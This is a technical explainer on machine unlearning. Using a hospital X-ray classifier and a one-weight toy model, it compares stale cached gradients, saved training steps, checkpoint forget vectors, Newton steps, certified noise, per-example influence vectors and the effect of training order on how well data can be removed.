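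The tester should vary the shift in the data separately from the drift in the weights. The tester could fine-tune on CIFAR-10 images held back from the original training, on a mildly shifted set, and on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast and added grain, which would resemble images from the hospital's new X-ray machine. CIFAR-10.1 is too small for the mild shift because fine-tuning on it would leave no images for testing. *CIFAR 10.2*, by Lu, Nott and colleagues, is a larger alternative, with 10,000 training images and 2,000 test images. The tester should use the same number of images from each source and compare models whose weights have moved equally far. Otherwise a larger shift would also cause more drift, and the tester couldn't separate the two effects.

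The experiment should use forget sets of two sizes. A random 10% of the training data would allow comparison with the published results. A set of 100 images, or 0.2% of the training data, would be close to the proportion in the hospital's case, which was forty scans out of 22,000. Each image in the smaller set would change the measured accuracy by a full percentage point, so the tester would need to average over perhaps twenty such sets.

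All these models need a reference trained in two stages without the forget set. The tester should also fine-tune a copy of that reference on the whole retain set for as long as Reload does in its last stage. Comparing the unlearned model with this copy would keep differences in training order from being mistaken for failures of unlearning. Training several references with different seeds would also show the KL divergence between retrained models, which is the smallest that unlearning can reasonably be expected to reach.

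The tester should measure forget accuracy after the ascent step, after the reset and at the end, because the final score alone can't show whether the removal failed or was later undone. The last stage might repair the damage from a stale gradient, but it could also undo a successful removal. In CIFAR-10 experiments with unusual images of aeroplanes, *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025) found that fine-tuning an unlearned model on the retain set alone restored its performance on the forget set.

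| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The stale cache leaves the model further from the reference than the cumulative cache, and the difference grows with drift | Recomputing is necessary, and the point where the difference appears gives a threshold |
| The stale and cumulative caches do equally well, and both beat the random reset | Reload tolerates this much staleness |
| All six versions do equally well | Fine-tuning on the retain set does the work, and the hospital needs no cache |
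| The cache refreshed on original data does worse than the cumulative one, but matches it when the tester subtracts only original images | The two sums must cover the same data, but needn't include the fine-tuning data |
| At equal drift, the stale cache does worse under a larger shift | Distance moved is not enough to decide when to refresh |
| The cumulative cache and the direct gradient give different results | The gradient computation contains an error, and the other comparisons are unreliable until someone fixes it |

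The answer may well depend on the size of the forget set. If it is a random 10% of the data, the six versions could end with similar results, because the last stage trains on the other 90% until the loss stops improving. A stale cache is more likely to do visible harm when the forget set has only 100 images, because its error can then be many times larger than the gradient the tester wants.

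## Unlearning from saved checkpoints, weight changes and curvature

A cached gradient describes the model at one moment, so the hospital has to replace it after every round of fine-tuning. The hospital could instead use information that goes stale in different ways. It could log every training step, keep copies of the model from earlier in training, store an estimate of each patient's effect on the weights, or use the curvature of the loss to work out what weights retraining would have produced.

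The one-weight example allows a rough comparison. Fine-tuning moved its weight from 0.1 to −0.1, and the reference's from 0 to −0.167.

### Saved training steps

Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh proposed amnesiac unlearning in *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (2020). At every training step, the developer saves the change in the weights and a list of the examples in that batch. To remove a forget set, the developer subtracts every change that came from a batch containing one of its examples:

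θ′ = θ − Σ uₜ

Here uₜ is the weight change at step t, and the sum covers only the affected steps. *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022) notes that the method has no guarantees, but that removing two sets one after the other gives the same result as removing them together.

The hospital can do this subtraction however much the model has changed since, but the result may be poor because each batch also contained other patients' scans. With batches of 128, one pass over 20,000 scans takes 157 steps, and the patient's forty scans would fall into about 35 of them. The hospital would subtract more than a fifth of its training steps to remove 0.2% of its data.

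The subtraction also doesn't account for how earlier steps changed later ones. Suppose the developer of the one-weight model alternates between a batch of the ten forget points and a batch of the ninety retained points, with a step size of 0.001. Once training has settled, each forget batch raises the weight by about 0.009 and the next retained batch lowers it again. Over 1,000 rounds, the upward steps add up to about 9. Subtracting them takes the weight to roughly −9, but the correct value before fine-tuning is 0. In a network that has memorised its training images, late updates are small, so the overshoot should be smaller.

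*Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) similarly states that amnesiac unlearning works for a small number of examples, but that the model gets worse as more batches are affected and then needs a short period of retraining.

Storage is another obstacle. If the hospital trained for 400 epochs, it would have to save 62,800 weight changes of 45 megabytes each, or about 2.8 terabytes. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) write in *Revisiting the Past* that they know of no one who has used the method on a large language model. They also point out that the developer has to start the log before training begins.

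In *DeltaGrad* (2020), Wu, Dobriban and Davidson use a log to make retraining faster. They save the weights and the full gradient at each step, then replay the training without the forget set. The replayed run passes through slightly different weights, so the saved gradients are stale, and DeltaGrad corrects them:

∇L(D; v) ≈ ∇L(D; w) + B(v − w)

The original run had weights w at this step, and the replayed run has weights v. B is an estimate of the Hessian that takes little compute. The algorithm builds B from the few steps at which it computes the full gradient and measures how much the gradient has changed. The algorithm then subtracts the forget set's gradient at v, so the developer must still have those examples. The team tested the method on models such as logistic regression, a simple linear classifier.

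Fine-tuning harms this log less than it harms a single cached gradient, provided the hospital also logs the fine-tuning. The correction only has to cover the distance between the two runs at the same step. In the one-weight example, the runs are 0.1 apart after the original training and 0.067 apart after fine-tuning, although fine-tuning moved the weight by 0.2.

A similar correction could in principle repair Reload's stale cache. In the one-weight example, adding the curvature times the drift (100 × −0.2) changes the cached gradient from 0 to −20, which is the value a refresh on the original data gives. The correction is exact only because the example's loss is quadratic. For the hospital, small errors in the correction for each of 20,000 scans could still add up to more than the gradient of the patient's forty scans. Computing the correction exactly would require a pass over all the scans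 and take more work than refreshing the cache.

### Earlier checkpoints

Developers of large models routinely save *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights at different points in training. Rezaei and colleagues use them in a method called Model State Arithmetic. They take a checkpoint from before the model saw the forget set, with weights θ₀, and fine-tune it on the forget set to get θ₁. The difference, θ₁ − θ₀, is the *forget vector*. They subtract it from the current model:

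θ′ = θ − α(θ₁ − θ₀)

The number α sets how much to subtract. If retained data are available, the method also fine-tunes the checkpoint on a small sample of them and adds a multiple of the resulting weight change, which helps preserve what the model should keep.

In one test, they fine-tuned OLMo-2-7B, an open language model, on facts about 200 invented authors and then removed 10% of the authors. OLMo's developers publish its checkpoints, so the team could compute the forget vector from checkpoints of several ages. The base model had trained on about 4 trillion *tokens*, or pieces of words. The team used GPT-4o, another language model, to classify each answer as closest to the original fact, the retrained reference's answer or some other wrong answer.

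| Source of the update | No longer gave the original fact | Matched the reference's answer | Kept facts about other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 19% | 14% | 94% |
| Checkpoint at 500 billion tokens | 78% | 31% | 64% |
| Checkpoint at 2,207 billion tokens | 76% | 40% | 85% |
| Checkpoint at 3,691 billion tokens | 83% | 44% | 85% |
| Checkpoint at 3,859 billion tokens | 82% | 45% | 83% |
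| Checkpoint just before the authors | 84% | 42% | 82% |
| Forget vector from the current model | 53% | 26% | 82% |
| NPO, which lowers the probability of the forgotten answers | 71% | 30% | 76% |
| RMU, which scrambles the model's internal signals on the forget set | 92% | 8% | 94% |

The checkpoint at 3,691 billion tokens was about 300 billion tokens older than the final base model, but it worked about as well as the newest checkpoint. With the checkpoint at 500 billion tokens, the forget vector did much more damage to facts about the other authors. RMU removed the most facts, but it often made the model refuse to answer, which could reveal that someone had removed facts about the target authors.

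Even the best forget vector matched the reference's answer less than half the time. This may not be a failure, because a second retrained model might also give wrong answers that differ from the reference's. The reference scored 99% only because GPT-4o was comparing the reference with itself.

In this test, Rezaei and colleagues tuned all the methods, including the choice of α, on a score that partly measured agreement with the retrained reference. A developer without that reference would have to choose α using a trial removal or a weaker measure.

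They also tested removing four of 29 books they had trained OLMo on. With the newest checkpoint, the model kept its knowledge of the other books, scoring 0.65 compared with the reference model's 0.67. With the checkpoint at 2,207 billion tokens, its score on those books was 0.45. A membership inference attack on that second model had an AUC of 0.04, far below the reference model's 0.45. The team counts any AUC below the reference model's as a full success, but an attacker who reversed the guesses would reach an AUC of 0.96, because the old forget vector had made the removed books stand out.

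### When fine-tuning comes after the data to be removed

In those tests, the forget set was part of the last training stage. In another experiment, Rezaei and colleagues followed the same order as the hospital. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the invented authors, then fine-tuned it on about 20 million tokens of ordinary web text. Their reference model went through both stages without the forgotten authors.

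| Model | No longer gave the original fact | Matched the reference's answer | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 48% | 24% | 9 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Forget vector from the base model | 79% | 39% | 0.42 |
| Forget vector from the instruction-tuned model | 83% | 45% | 0.70 |
| Forget vector from after the authors but before the web text | 73% | 37% | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reference | 83% | 98% | 1 |

Two of the three checkpoints were saved before the model trained on the invented authors, and both worked by the same 0.05 threshold as in the Reload test on those authors. The third, saved after that training, was the most recent but did worst. Whether a checkpoint had already been trained on the forget set therefore seems to matter more than its age.

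The result is encouraging but limited. Training on the web text alone had made the model lose many of the facts, since the same model without that stage had lost only 5% of them. The experiment also didn't include other unlearning methods for comparison. Rezaei and colleagues consider the p-value a very sensitive measure. In a test on the larger Llama-3.1-8B with no later fine-tuning, the forget vector from the instruction-tuned model reached a p-value of only 0.04.

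When they trained on the authors a second time after the web text, the best checkpoints were again those from before the model was first trained on the authors. This seriously limits the hospital, because the patient's forty scans were in the training data from the first epoch, and the only checkpoint from before then is the untrained network. Nobody would expect a forget vector computed from random weights to suit a trained classifier. The hospital would have a suitable checkpoint if it had started from a public image model, or if the patient's scans had come from the new machine.

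The hospital needs the forget set to compute a forget vector, but not to subtract it. The vector depends only on the old checkpoint and the forget set, so it is the same whether the hospital computes it before or after the later fine-tuning. The hospital could compute it on the day of the request, delete the scans and subtract the vector later. Until then, the hospital would have to protect the vector, because anyone who added it to the old checkpoint would have a model fine-tuned on that patient's scans alone.

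### Moving a weight change to another version of the model

Subtracting an old forget vector relies on a change learned in one version of a model having a similar effect in another, which it sometimes does. Rezaei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on false statements about well-known people and things, which lowered its accuracy on questions about them from 64.8% to 44.3%. A forget vector from the base model, which had no instruction training, raised accuracy to 59.4%, and one from the instruction-tuned model raised it to 64.0%. The best other method reached 49.2%.

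The team then ran other unlearning methods on an old checkpoint, measured how each one changed the weights, and added a multiple of that change to the current model. The table shows the share of facts about the remaining authors that Llama-3.2-1B kept after unlearning 10% of the authors.

| Method | Update from the current model | Update from the base model | Update from the instruction-tuned model |
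|---|---|---|---|
| Forget vector | 46% | 87% | 85% |
| NPO | 92% | 53% | 71% |
| RMU | 97% | 36% | 77% |
| GradDiff | 90% | 61% | 40% |
| SatImp | 77% | 31% | 51% |
| UNDIAL | 89% | 39% | 39% |

Older checkpoints made the forget vector much better at preserving other facts, but made all five other methods worse. Eight of the ten updates transferred with those five methods also matched the reference's answers less often than the same method did on the current model.

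A likely reason is that a forget vector reproduces the training that the developer wants to undo, and a checkpoint that was never trained on the forget set can still be trained on it. The other methods are meant to suppress knowledge or change the model's answers. An old checkpoint has no knowledge of the invented authors to suppress, so the update mostly reflects damage to other abilities. Rezaei and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

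The forget vector also avoids the main weakness of a stale cached gradient. It is the difference between two models that start from the same checkpoint and differ only because of the forget set, so changes in the gradients of the other 19,960 scans don't affect it. If drift changes the average gradient per scan by a tenth of the length of a typical forget-set gradient, a short fine-tuning run on the forty scans would be off by roughly a tenth. The cached subtraction would be off by fifty times the forget-set gradient itself.

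In the one-weight example, a checkpoint at 0 gives the forget points a gradient of −10, close to the current −11, while the stale cached estimate is +9. A much older checkpoint at −1 gives −20. This is too large but has the right sign, so a smaller α would correct it. A real network has millions of weights, so an old vector can also point partly in the wrong direction, which no choice of α can fix.

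### Newton steps and the minimum they assume

Curvature lets a developer estimate the result of retraining without doing it. For a loss shaped like a bowl, dividing the slope by the curvature gives the distance to the bottom. *Newton's method* does this for many weights at once, using the inverse of the Hessian:

θ′ = θ − H⁻¹∇L(R; θ)

Here H is the Hessian of the loss on the retained data. Before fine-tuning, the one-weight model was at 0.1, where the loss on the retained points had gradient 9 and curvature 90. The step lowers the weight by 9/90 = 0.1 to 0, the weight that retraining gives.

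*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019) used one such step on linear models with a penalty that gives the loss a single minimum. The computation needed to invert the Hessian grows with the cube of the number of weights, so researchers use approximations for neural networks.

If the loss isn't quadratic, one step stops short of the true minimum or goes past it. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) studies the remaining error in a form of logistic regression where the number of examples grows along with the number of weights. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of weights after one step, and with the 1.5th power of that number after two. Going from 100 weights to 10,000 would therefore reduce the error about tenfold with one step and about a thousandfold with two.

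Many versions use the forget set's gradient in place of the retained data's. At a minimum of the training loss, the two gradients are equal and opposite, so either gives the same answer. Fine-tuning breaks this equality. In the fine-tuned one-weight model, the 110 retained points, old and new, have a gradient of −1 and a curvature of 110, so a Newton step moves the weight from −0.1 to −0.091. Using the forget points' gradient of −11 instead moves it to −0.2. The staged reference is at −0.167.

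The first result, −0.091, is the weight the model would reach if trained to convergence on all 110 retained points at once. A Newton step on the cumulative data therefore moves the weight towards the result of single-stage training, even when the deployed model was trained in two stages. In this case, the step leaves the weight further from the staged reference than it was before unlearning.

### The certified guarantee and its noise

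Certified unlearning adds random noise to hide the difference between the unlearned and retrained models. The guarantee has two parameters, ε and δ. For any set S of possible models,

P(unlearned model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model in S) + δ,

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. When ε and δ are small, nobody who sees the final weights can reliably tell which procedure produced them. In the definition used by Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*, the retrained model receives noise too. Without it, the retrained model could be a single fixed point that nobody would mistake for a noisy one.

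Suppose the developer can prove that the unlearned weights are no further than c from the retrained ones. The standard deviation of the noise on each weight must then be at least

σ = c√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.001, σ is about 3.8c. The developer adds separate noise to every weight, so for the hospital's 11 million weights the noise vector has a length of roughly 12,500c. The classifier can remain accurate only if c is tiny. Fine-tuning makes it harder to prove that c is small, because the usual proofs assume that the model starts at a minimum.

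A certificate guarantees little if ε is large. Qiao and colleagues used ε = 1 and δ = 0.001 for logistic regression, but ε = 100 and δ = 0.1 for a small neural network. With ε = 100, the inequality would still hold if one probability were about 10⁴³ times the other. Anyone who receives a certificate should therefore check both ε and δ.

*A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (Guo and Cao, 2026) studies biased deletion requests. If everyone in one region asks for deletion, for example, the retained data no longer resemble the original set. The shift here is between the data before and after deletion, whereas in the hospital example it is between the old and new X-ray machines. Biased deletion can move the minimum far from the original weights, into a region where the curvature is different. A single Newton step then misses the minimum, which increases the bound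 c and therefore the noise.

They take several smaller steps instead. Each step must stay within a *trust region*, where the quadratic approximation should hold. The limit on each step's length is at most the length of the gradient divided by a local estimate of how fast the gradient can change. The algorithm compares the actual fall in the loss with the predicted fall. If the two are close enough, it accepts the step and recomputes the gradient and curvature. Otherwise it reduces the limit and tries again.

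Guo and Cao tested the method on small image classifiers with strongly biased deletions. On CIFAR-10, the unlearned model scored 3.15 points below its retrained reference, while an earlier one-step method scored 9.28 points below its own reference. On handwritten digits, the gaps were 1.37 and 4.18 points. The two methods had slightly different references, which scored 76.8 and 78.4 on CIFAR-10, and Guo and Cao acknowledge that this may explain part of the difference.

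The proof requires the loss to curve upwards by at least a fixed amount at every point the algorithm reaches. Adding a penalty on large weights meets this requirement. The proof therefore applies to the minimum of the penalised loss, which matches the result of retraining only if the developer retrains with the same penalty.

A trust region makes reaching the minimum more reliable but doesn't change where the minimum is. In the one-weight example, it would still lead to −0.091. Guo and Cao start from a model at its original minimum and don't test one that has since been fine-tuned on other data.

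*Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) avoids stale records for convex models, whose losses have no separate valleys. After each addition or deletion, it takes a few gradient steps on the current dataset, starting from the previous model, and then adds noise. A strongly convex loss has one minimum that doesn't depend on the order in which the data arrived, so the method can handle any sequence of additions and deletions without becoming slower.

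The hospital could use this approach by training only a linear final layer on top of a fixed network, as long as that network had never been trained on patients' scans. This would probably reduce accuracy. The hospital would also have to train the final layer on old and new scans together, because a layer fine-tuned only on the new scans would not be near the loss minimum for the whole dataset.

### One stored vector per patient

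Qiao and colleagues follow each example's effect through training and store the result. For every example, they keep a vector a that estimates how the final weights would differ if the example had never been there. It starts at zero. At each training step, they update it by

a ← (I − ηH)a,

where I leaves the vector unchanged and H is the Hessian of the current batch. If the batch contains the example, they also add η/b times that example's gradient, where b is the batch size. The multiplication accounts for the way later steps shrink or enlarge an earlier difference. Software can multiply a Hessian by a vector without writing out the Hessian, in a small multiple of the time needed for one gradient.

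To unlearn an example, the developer adds its vector to the weights and then adds noise. To unlearn several examples, the developer adds the sum of their vectors. This takes milliseconds and requires neither the forget set nor the retain set. The method doesn't assume that the model has reached a minimum, so it suits a model that keeps changing.

The vector still goes stale unless the developer updates it to account for the fine-tuning. In the one-weight example, the combined vector for the forget points is −0.09 after the original training, close to the true difference of −0.1. Fine-tuning moves every starting weight a third of the way to −0.5, so it shrinks the distance between any two starting weights by a third. Shrinking the vector by a third gives −0.06. Adding this to the fine-tuned weight of −0.1 gives −0.16, close to the reference's −0.167, whereas adding the old vector would give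 −0.19.

The fine-tuning batches don't contain the patient's old scans, so the hospital could update the vector even after deleting those scans. Qiao and colleagues use a similar update when they fine-tune a model to repair the damage from many deletions. They call this a preliminary attempt, and they fine-tune on the remaining original data rather than a new kind of data.

The main experiments used small models trained to recognise handwritten digits. With 20% of the data removed, a neural network with 21,840 weights scored 91.5% on test images, 2.25 points below a retrained network. Two methods based on stored Hessians scored 10.25 and 11 points below the retrained network. This comparison used the very weak guarantee of ε = 100. Without noise, and with 30% of the data removed, the predicted and actual changes in the forget set's loss had a rank correlation of 0.81.

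Preparing the vectors took 534 seconds for that network, while retraining separately for every request would have taken about 690 seconds. Most of the work is therefore done before a request arrives. If the hospital had 500 patients with forty scans each, it could store one vector per patient in about 23 gigabytes, but it would have to update all of them at each of 62,800 training steps and throughout every round of fine-tuning. That is worthwhile only if the hospital expects many requests or has to answer them immediately.

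Training also has to be stable. If the curvature is too sharp for the step size, each update enlarges the vector and its errors. Qiao and colleagues found much larger errors with step sizes above 0.1. They say they know of no popular problem with a non-convex loss that meets all the conditions of their main theorem. They also note that the stored vectors could leak private information, and suggest that each user keep their own.

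### Estimating influence through several stages

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces Source, a method that follows an example's effect in much the same way but needs only a few checkpoints. Source estimates how removing training data would change a model's predictions. Bae and colleagues built it to explain models, not to edit them, but its estimates could help judge an unlearning method.

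Source divides training into segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. For an example used only in the first of two stages, the estimated change in the final weights from removing it is

(1/N) · e^(−ηKH₂) · r₁.

N is the number of examples in the first stage, and r₁/N estimates the change at the end of that stage. The middle factor represents how the second stage alters this change, where K is the number of second-stage steps and H₂ is the average Hessian during them. The factor is close to zero in directions where the loss curves steeply, so fine-tuning erases the example's effect there, and close to one in flat directions, where the effect survives. Fine-tuning on the new machine's scans may therefore remove only some of the patient's influence.

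*Influence functions*, the standard method, use the same kind of curvature calculation as a Newton step. They can't separate the two training stages, so Bae and colleagues had to combine the data from both. This assumes that the final model fits the combined data as well as possible, which is often false after fine-tuning.

The multi-stage test used two image collections, each with several kinds of images. One has handwritten digits rotated by 0, 15, 30, 45 or 60 degrees. The researchers trained a network on all but one kind, then trained it further on the kind they had left out. Each method predicted how removing data from the first stage would change the final model's outputs on images like those in the second. To check the predictions, the researchers retrained networks on 100 random halves of the data and measured how well the predicted order of the results matched the actual order.

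Source did better than influence functions and the other methods on both collections. Source with one trained network usually did better than the other methods even when they averaged over ten networks, both in these multi-stage tests and in tests on models whose training had stopped early.

The hospital wants to remove only 40 of 20,000 scans, while that test removed half the data. The request is closer to other tests in which the team removed a single example. Every method's predictions were much less accurate in those tests, partly because random differences between training runs can be larger than one example's effect. Source is therefore more promising for checking whether a large removal had roughly the right effect than for certifying the removal of one patient's data.

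### Choosing what to save

The storage figures below assume that the hospital trains a ResNet-18 on data from 500 patients for 400 epochs. They leave out the records needed for later fine-tuning.

| Record | Storage | Does removal need the patient's scans? | When must the hospital start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every weight change, for amnesiac unlearning | 2.8 TB | No | Before training |
| Weights and gradients at every step, for DeltaGrad | 5.7 TB | Yes | Before training |
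| One checkpoint that has not seen the scans, for a forget vector | 45 MB | Yes, to compute the vector | Before the scans enter training |
| One vector per patient | 23 GB, plus a temporary log of the training steps | No | Before training |
| Six checkpoints spread over both stages, for Source | 270 MB | Yes, to compute the estimate | During each stage |
| A full Hessian | About 480 TB | Usually | At the end of training |

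For a model that will keep changing, a checkpoint from before each new batch of data enters training takes fewer resources than any other useful record. Saving one before every fine-tuning run would prepare the hospital to remove any scans that first appear in that run. The hospital should also record which patients' scans entered at which stage, or it won't know which checkpoint predates the scans it is asked to remove.

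The hospital has no such checkpoint for scans from the original training unless it began with a pretrained network. It could divide the original data into groups of patients, train on them in sequence and save a checkpoint before adding each group. But the model might forget some of what it learned from the early groups, and there would still be no trained checkpoint from before the first group was added.

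Saved checkpoints are also a privacy risk. Neel and colleagues distinguish between unlearning that cleans only the published model and unlearning that also cleans everything the developer keeps. A hospital that removes a patient's influence from its deployed classifier but keeps checkpoints trained on that patient's scans has done only the first kind. After the removal, it should delete every checkpoint trained on the scans and keep the earlier ones for future unlearning requests.

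## How the order of training stages affects unlearning

Suppose the hospital avoids stale gradients by computing the exact gradient on the patient's forty scans at the current weights. This gives the direction that raises the loss on those scans, but not how far to move or where a model that had never trained on them would have ended up. Both depend on the order in which the classifier learned its data, and no one can recover that order from the weights.

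In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), Yu, He, Goyal and Arora studied *local unlearning*, which uses only gradients computed on the forget set. Gradient ascent on the forty scans is the simplest example. Local methods are fast because their running time depends on the size of the forget set, not the whole training set. The researchers argue that the results of local methods are *path-dependent*, meaning they change with the order of the training stages even when the data are the same.

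### The same data in opposite orders

The proof concerns linear models, which predict with a weighted sum of the inputs. A developer trains one model on dataset A and then on dataset B, and another on B and then on A. Each stage minimises the squared error on its own data plus a penalty for moving away from the weights it started with. The second stage therefore partly overrides the first, and the two models end up with weights that differ by Δ₀. If the data are drawn at random from continuous distributions, Δ₀ is nonzero with probability 1.

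Both models then go through the same gradient ascent on the same forget set. Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels the forget set's labels, and the difference after t steps is

Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀, with M = (2η/k)XᵀX.

Here X contains the inputs of the k forget-set examples and η is the step size. Each step stretches the difference in the directions that those inputs cover and leaves it unchanged in all others. After enough steps, the average squared distance between the two models' predictions on test data is at least

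c(1 + ρ)²ᵗ.

The number ρ is the average stretch per step, weighted by how much of Δ₀ lies in each stretched direction. The constant c is positive and depends on how different the models were at the start. With ρ = 0.05, the bound grows by a factor of 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130, over 50 steps. The bound holds only after enough steps because the unchanged part of the difference can at first cancel the stretched part in the predictions.

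Two models that are far apart can't both be close to one reference. If their predictions are more than 2 apart, for example, at least one model's predictions must be more than 1 away from the reference's. An operator who doesn't know the order of the stages has to treat both models the same way, so the method can't work for both.

In the one-weight example, the original training ends at 0.1 wherever it starts, because it runs until the loss reaches its minimum. The weight ends at −0.1 if fine-tuning comes afterwards, but at 0.1 if the developer trains on the fine-tuning data first and the original data second. The table shows gradient ascent with a step size of 0.005, which gives ρ = 0.05. Each reference went through the same stages in the same order, but without the forget points.

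| Order of training | Weight before unlearning | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 50 steps | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, then fine-tuning data | −0.1 | −0.155 | −0.213 | −11.6 | −0.167 |
| Fine-tuning data, then original data | 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.008 | −9.3 | 0 |

One step is about right for the first model, and two for the second. Someone who received only the trained weight and the forget points could not tell how many steps to take.

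After 50 steps the two weights are 2.3 apart instead of 0.2, so the squared distance has grown about 130 times, as the formula predicts. But by then both are so far from either reference that the distance between them hardly matters. Gradient ascent ruins any model if it runs long enough, so everyone who uses it stops early. More usefully, the formula shows that ascent never brings the two weights closer together, even in the first few steps. Since they start 0.2 apart, at least one of them will be 0.1 or more from any single reference after both have taken the same number of steps.

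The formula applies to any two linear models that start out different, whatever the reason. Two neural networks that learn the same data in the same order also differ by chance, and ascent may well enlarge that difference too. When Yu and colleagues repeated some of their language-model experiments with four random seeds, the results for each order were close for the first few unlearning steps and then spread out.

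### Moving one dataset through four positions

Yu and colleagues tested whether order matters in real language models by fine-tuning five models from the Llama and Qwen families, with between 1 and 14 billion weights. Each model learned four datasets in turn. Three of them, which always came in the same order, were made up of 4,000 examples of following instructions, 4,000 questions about invented authors, and 8,000 mathematics problems. The fourth, with 4,500 examples, was the dataset to be forgotten, and it came first, second, third or last.

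This produced 20 fine-tuned models. The team then applied three local methods to each of them:

- Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the forget set's answers directly.
- NPO, or negative preference optimisation, pushes less hard once an answer has become much less likely than it was before unlearning.
- SimNPO works similarly but doesn't compare the model with its earlier self.

The forget score is the fall in the average log probability of the target response and 20 phrases with a similar meaning. With the same data, and gradient ascent at the same settings, the score for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was 14.9 when it had learned the forget set first and 2.9 when it had learned it last. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability of those phrases fell by a factor of about 3 million in the first case and about 18 in the second.

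As a side effect, the models also lost accuracy on mathematics problems, though mathematics was not a target of the unlearning. The size of this loss differed by over 20% between orders, with the largest differences in the 13- and 14-billion-weight models.

Testing a model before unlearning doesn't always reveal the order of its training stages, so two models with the same test results can need different treatment. In both the 1-billion and the 8-billion Llama models, two of the orders produced almost identical predictions on the forget set and the retained data, but the models diverged once unlearning began.

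All four versions of the model can fairly be compared with one reference, even though their training histories differ. The three retained datasets always came in the same order (instructions, authors, mathematics), so leaving out the fourth gives the same staged reference for every version, apart from random variation. If the versions behave very differently after unlearning, most of them must be wrong by that standard.

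The experiment doesn't show which order came closest to retraining, because the team's 80 listed models include no retrained reference. Without one, a forget score of 14.9 may be far too high and 2.9 may be about right. The team also ran most of the models only once, because fine-tuning a 14-billion-weight model through all four stages took a day on four high-end graphics processors.

### Why recent data was harder to forget

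Unlearning was slowest when it came straight after the model had learned the forget set, a pattern Yu and colleagues call the *recency effect*. This happened in every combination of model and method except SimNPO on the smallest Qwen model, where the score for the most recent position was still below average. Fine-tuning on other data in between therefore usually made forgetting faster.

The one-weight model behaves the same way. The gradient on the forget points was −11 when they came in the first stage, because fine-tuning had already moved the weight away from them, and −9 when they came in the last stage. The first ascent step is therefore about a fifth larger for the older data.

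A similar mechanism may operate in language models, because gradients are small on answers the model is nearly certain of, and fine-tuning on other data makes it less certain. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because some models with nearly identical initial predictions forgot at different speeds.

Yu and colleagues suggest that models struggle to forget data they have trained on very thoroughly. They point out that training usually finishes with a falling step size, which lets a model fit its last dataset closely. They found the effect with two step-size schedules, but both lower the step size at the end, so comparing them doesn't test the suggestion. They also restarted the schedule for each dataset, so every stage finished with small steps, not just the last one. A run with a constant step size would help settle this.

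Slower forgetting often came with less damage to other abilities, as one would expect if ascent had changed the model less. But at a high step size, the small Qwen model that had learned the forget set last was the slowest to forget it and also lost the most of what it should have kept. In a Llama model, the effect appeared only at larger step sizes.

For the hospital, the recency effect suggests that gradient ascent would work faster on the patient's old scans than on scans from the new machine. The fine-tuned model may already have partly forgotten the old data, which is a reason to take smaller steps with it. However, all four datasets in the experiment were added through fine-tuning, whereas the patient's scans were part of the original training. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, argues that facts added by fine-tuning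 tend to be isolated and easier to undo. Knowledge from the original training may be connected to much else that the model has to keep.

*Form and Function* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about age, finding that recent data is easier to unlearn. It examines optimisers that estimate curvature from stored records of recent changes in the weights and gradients. Deleted data can influence later training through these records even after the operator has corrected the weights, and recent data has had less time to spread into later records. The two findings are compatible because the studies measure difficulty differently. Yu and colleagues measured how quickly a model stops giving an answer, which can happen while other traces of the data remain. *Form and Function* measures how hard it is to restore the state that training would have reached without the data.

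### Forgetting one wording or several

In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues tested whether unlearning one answer also removes paraphrases of it. They used 40 prompts, each with three responses. Two gave the same kind of answer in different words, and the third gave a different answer. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the three sets of responses in all six orders, then used gradient ascent to remove one of the two similar wordings.

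In four orders, only the targeted wording became less likely. In the other two, the ones in which the model had learned the targeted wording first, its paraphrase also became less likely, and both wordings ended up less likely than the third response. The difference appeared after about five passes over the forget set and was clear after ten. This difference between orders fits the recency effect, but six runs on 40 prompts are too few to establish a rule.

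Yu and colleagues regard forgetting that covers paraphrases as deeper and usually more desirable. This is reasonable if the aim is to remove a piece of knowledge, but it conflicts with the aim of matching a retrained model. The paraphrases were in the retain set, so a model retrained on that set would still produce them. By that standard, the four orders with "superficial" forgetting may have come closer to the right result.

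The hospital faces the same choice on a smaller scale. If the patient asks the hospital to remove only their own scans, the classifier should still recognise the same type of fracture in other patients, and forgetting that spreads to similar images is an error. If the hospital finds that a whole batch of scans is mislabelled, it may want the forgetting to spread.

### Three properties that do not fit together

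From these results, Yu and colleagues derive a three-way trade-off. For a model trained in stages, an unlearning method can have at most two of these properties:

- It is *local*, so it needs only gradients on the forget set.
- It is *path-independent*, so it works without knowledge of the training history.
- It matches a retrained model.

Developers can give up the third property and judge unlearning by other measures, such as whether the model still reveals a private fact. This approach suits dangerous or outdated material better than a patient's scans. Developers can also give up locality and use the retain set. Yu and colleagues warn that this becomes difficult at scale, because the amount of retained data needed tends to grow with its variety.

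The theorem is narrower than the claimed trade-off because it covers only linear models and plain gradient ascent. The evidence for NPO, SimNPO and large networks comes from experiments. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that use the retain set, such as Reload. Order may still affect Reload, which its developers tested after fine-tuning on only one sequence of datasets.

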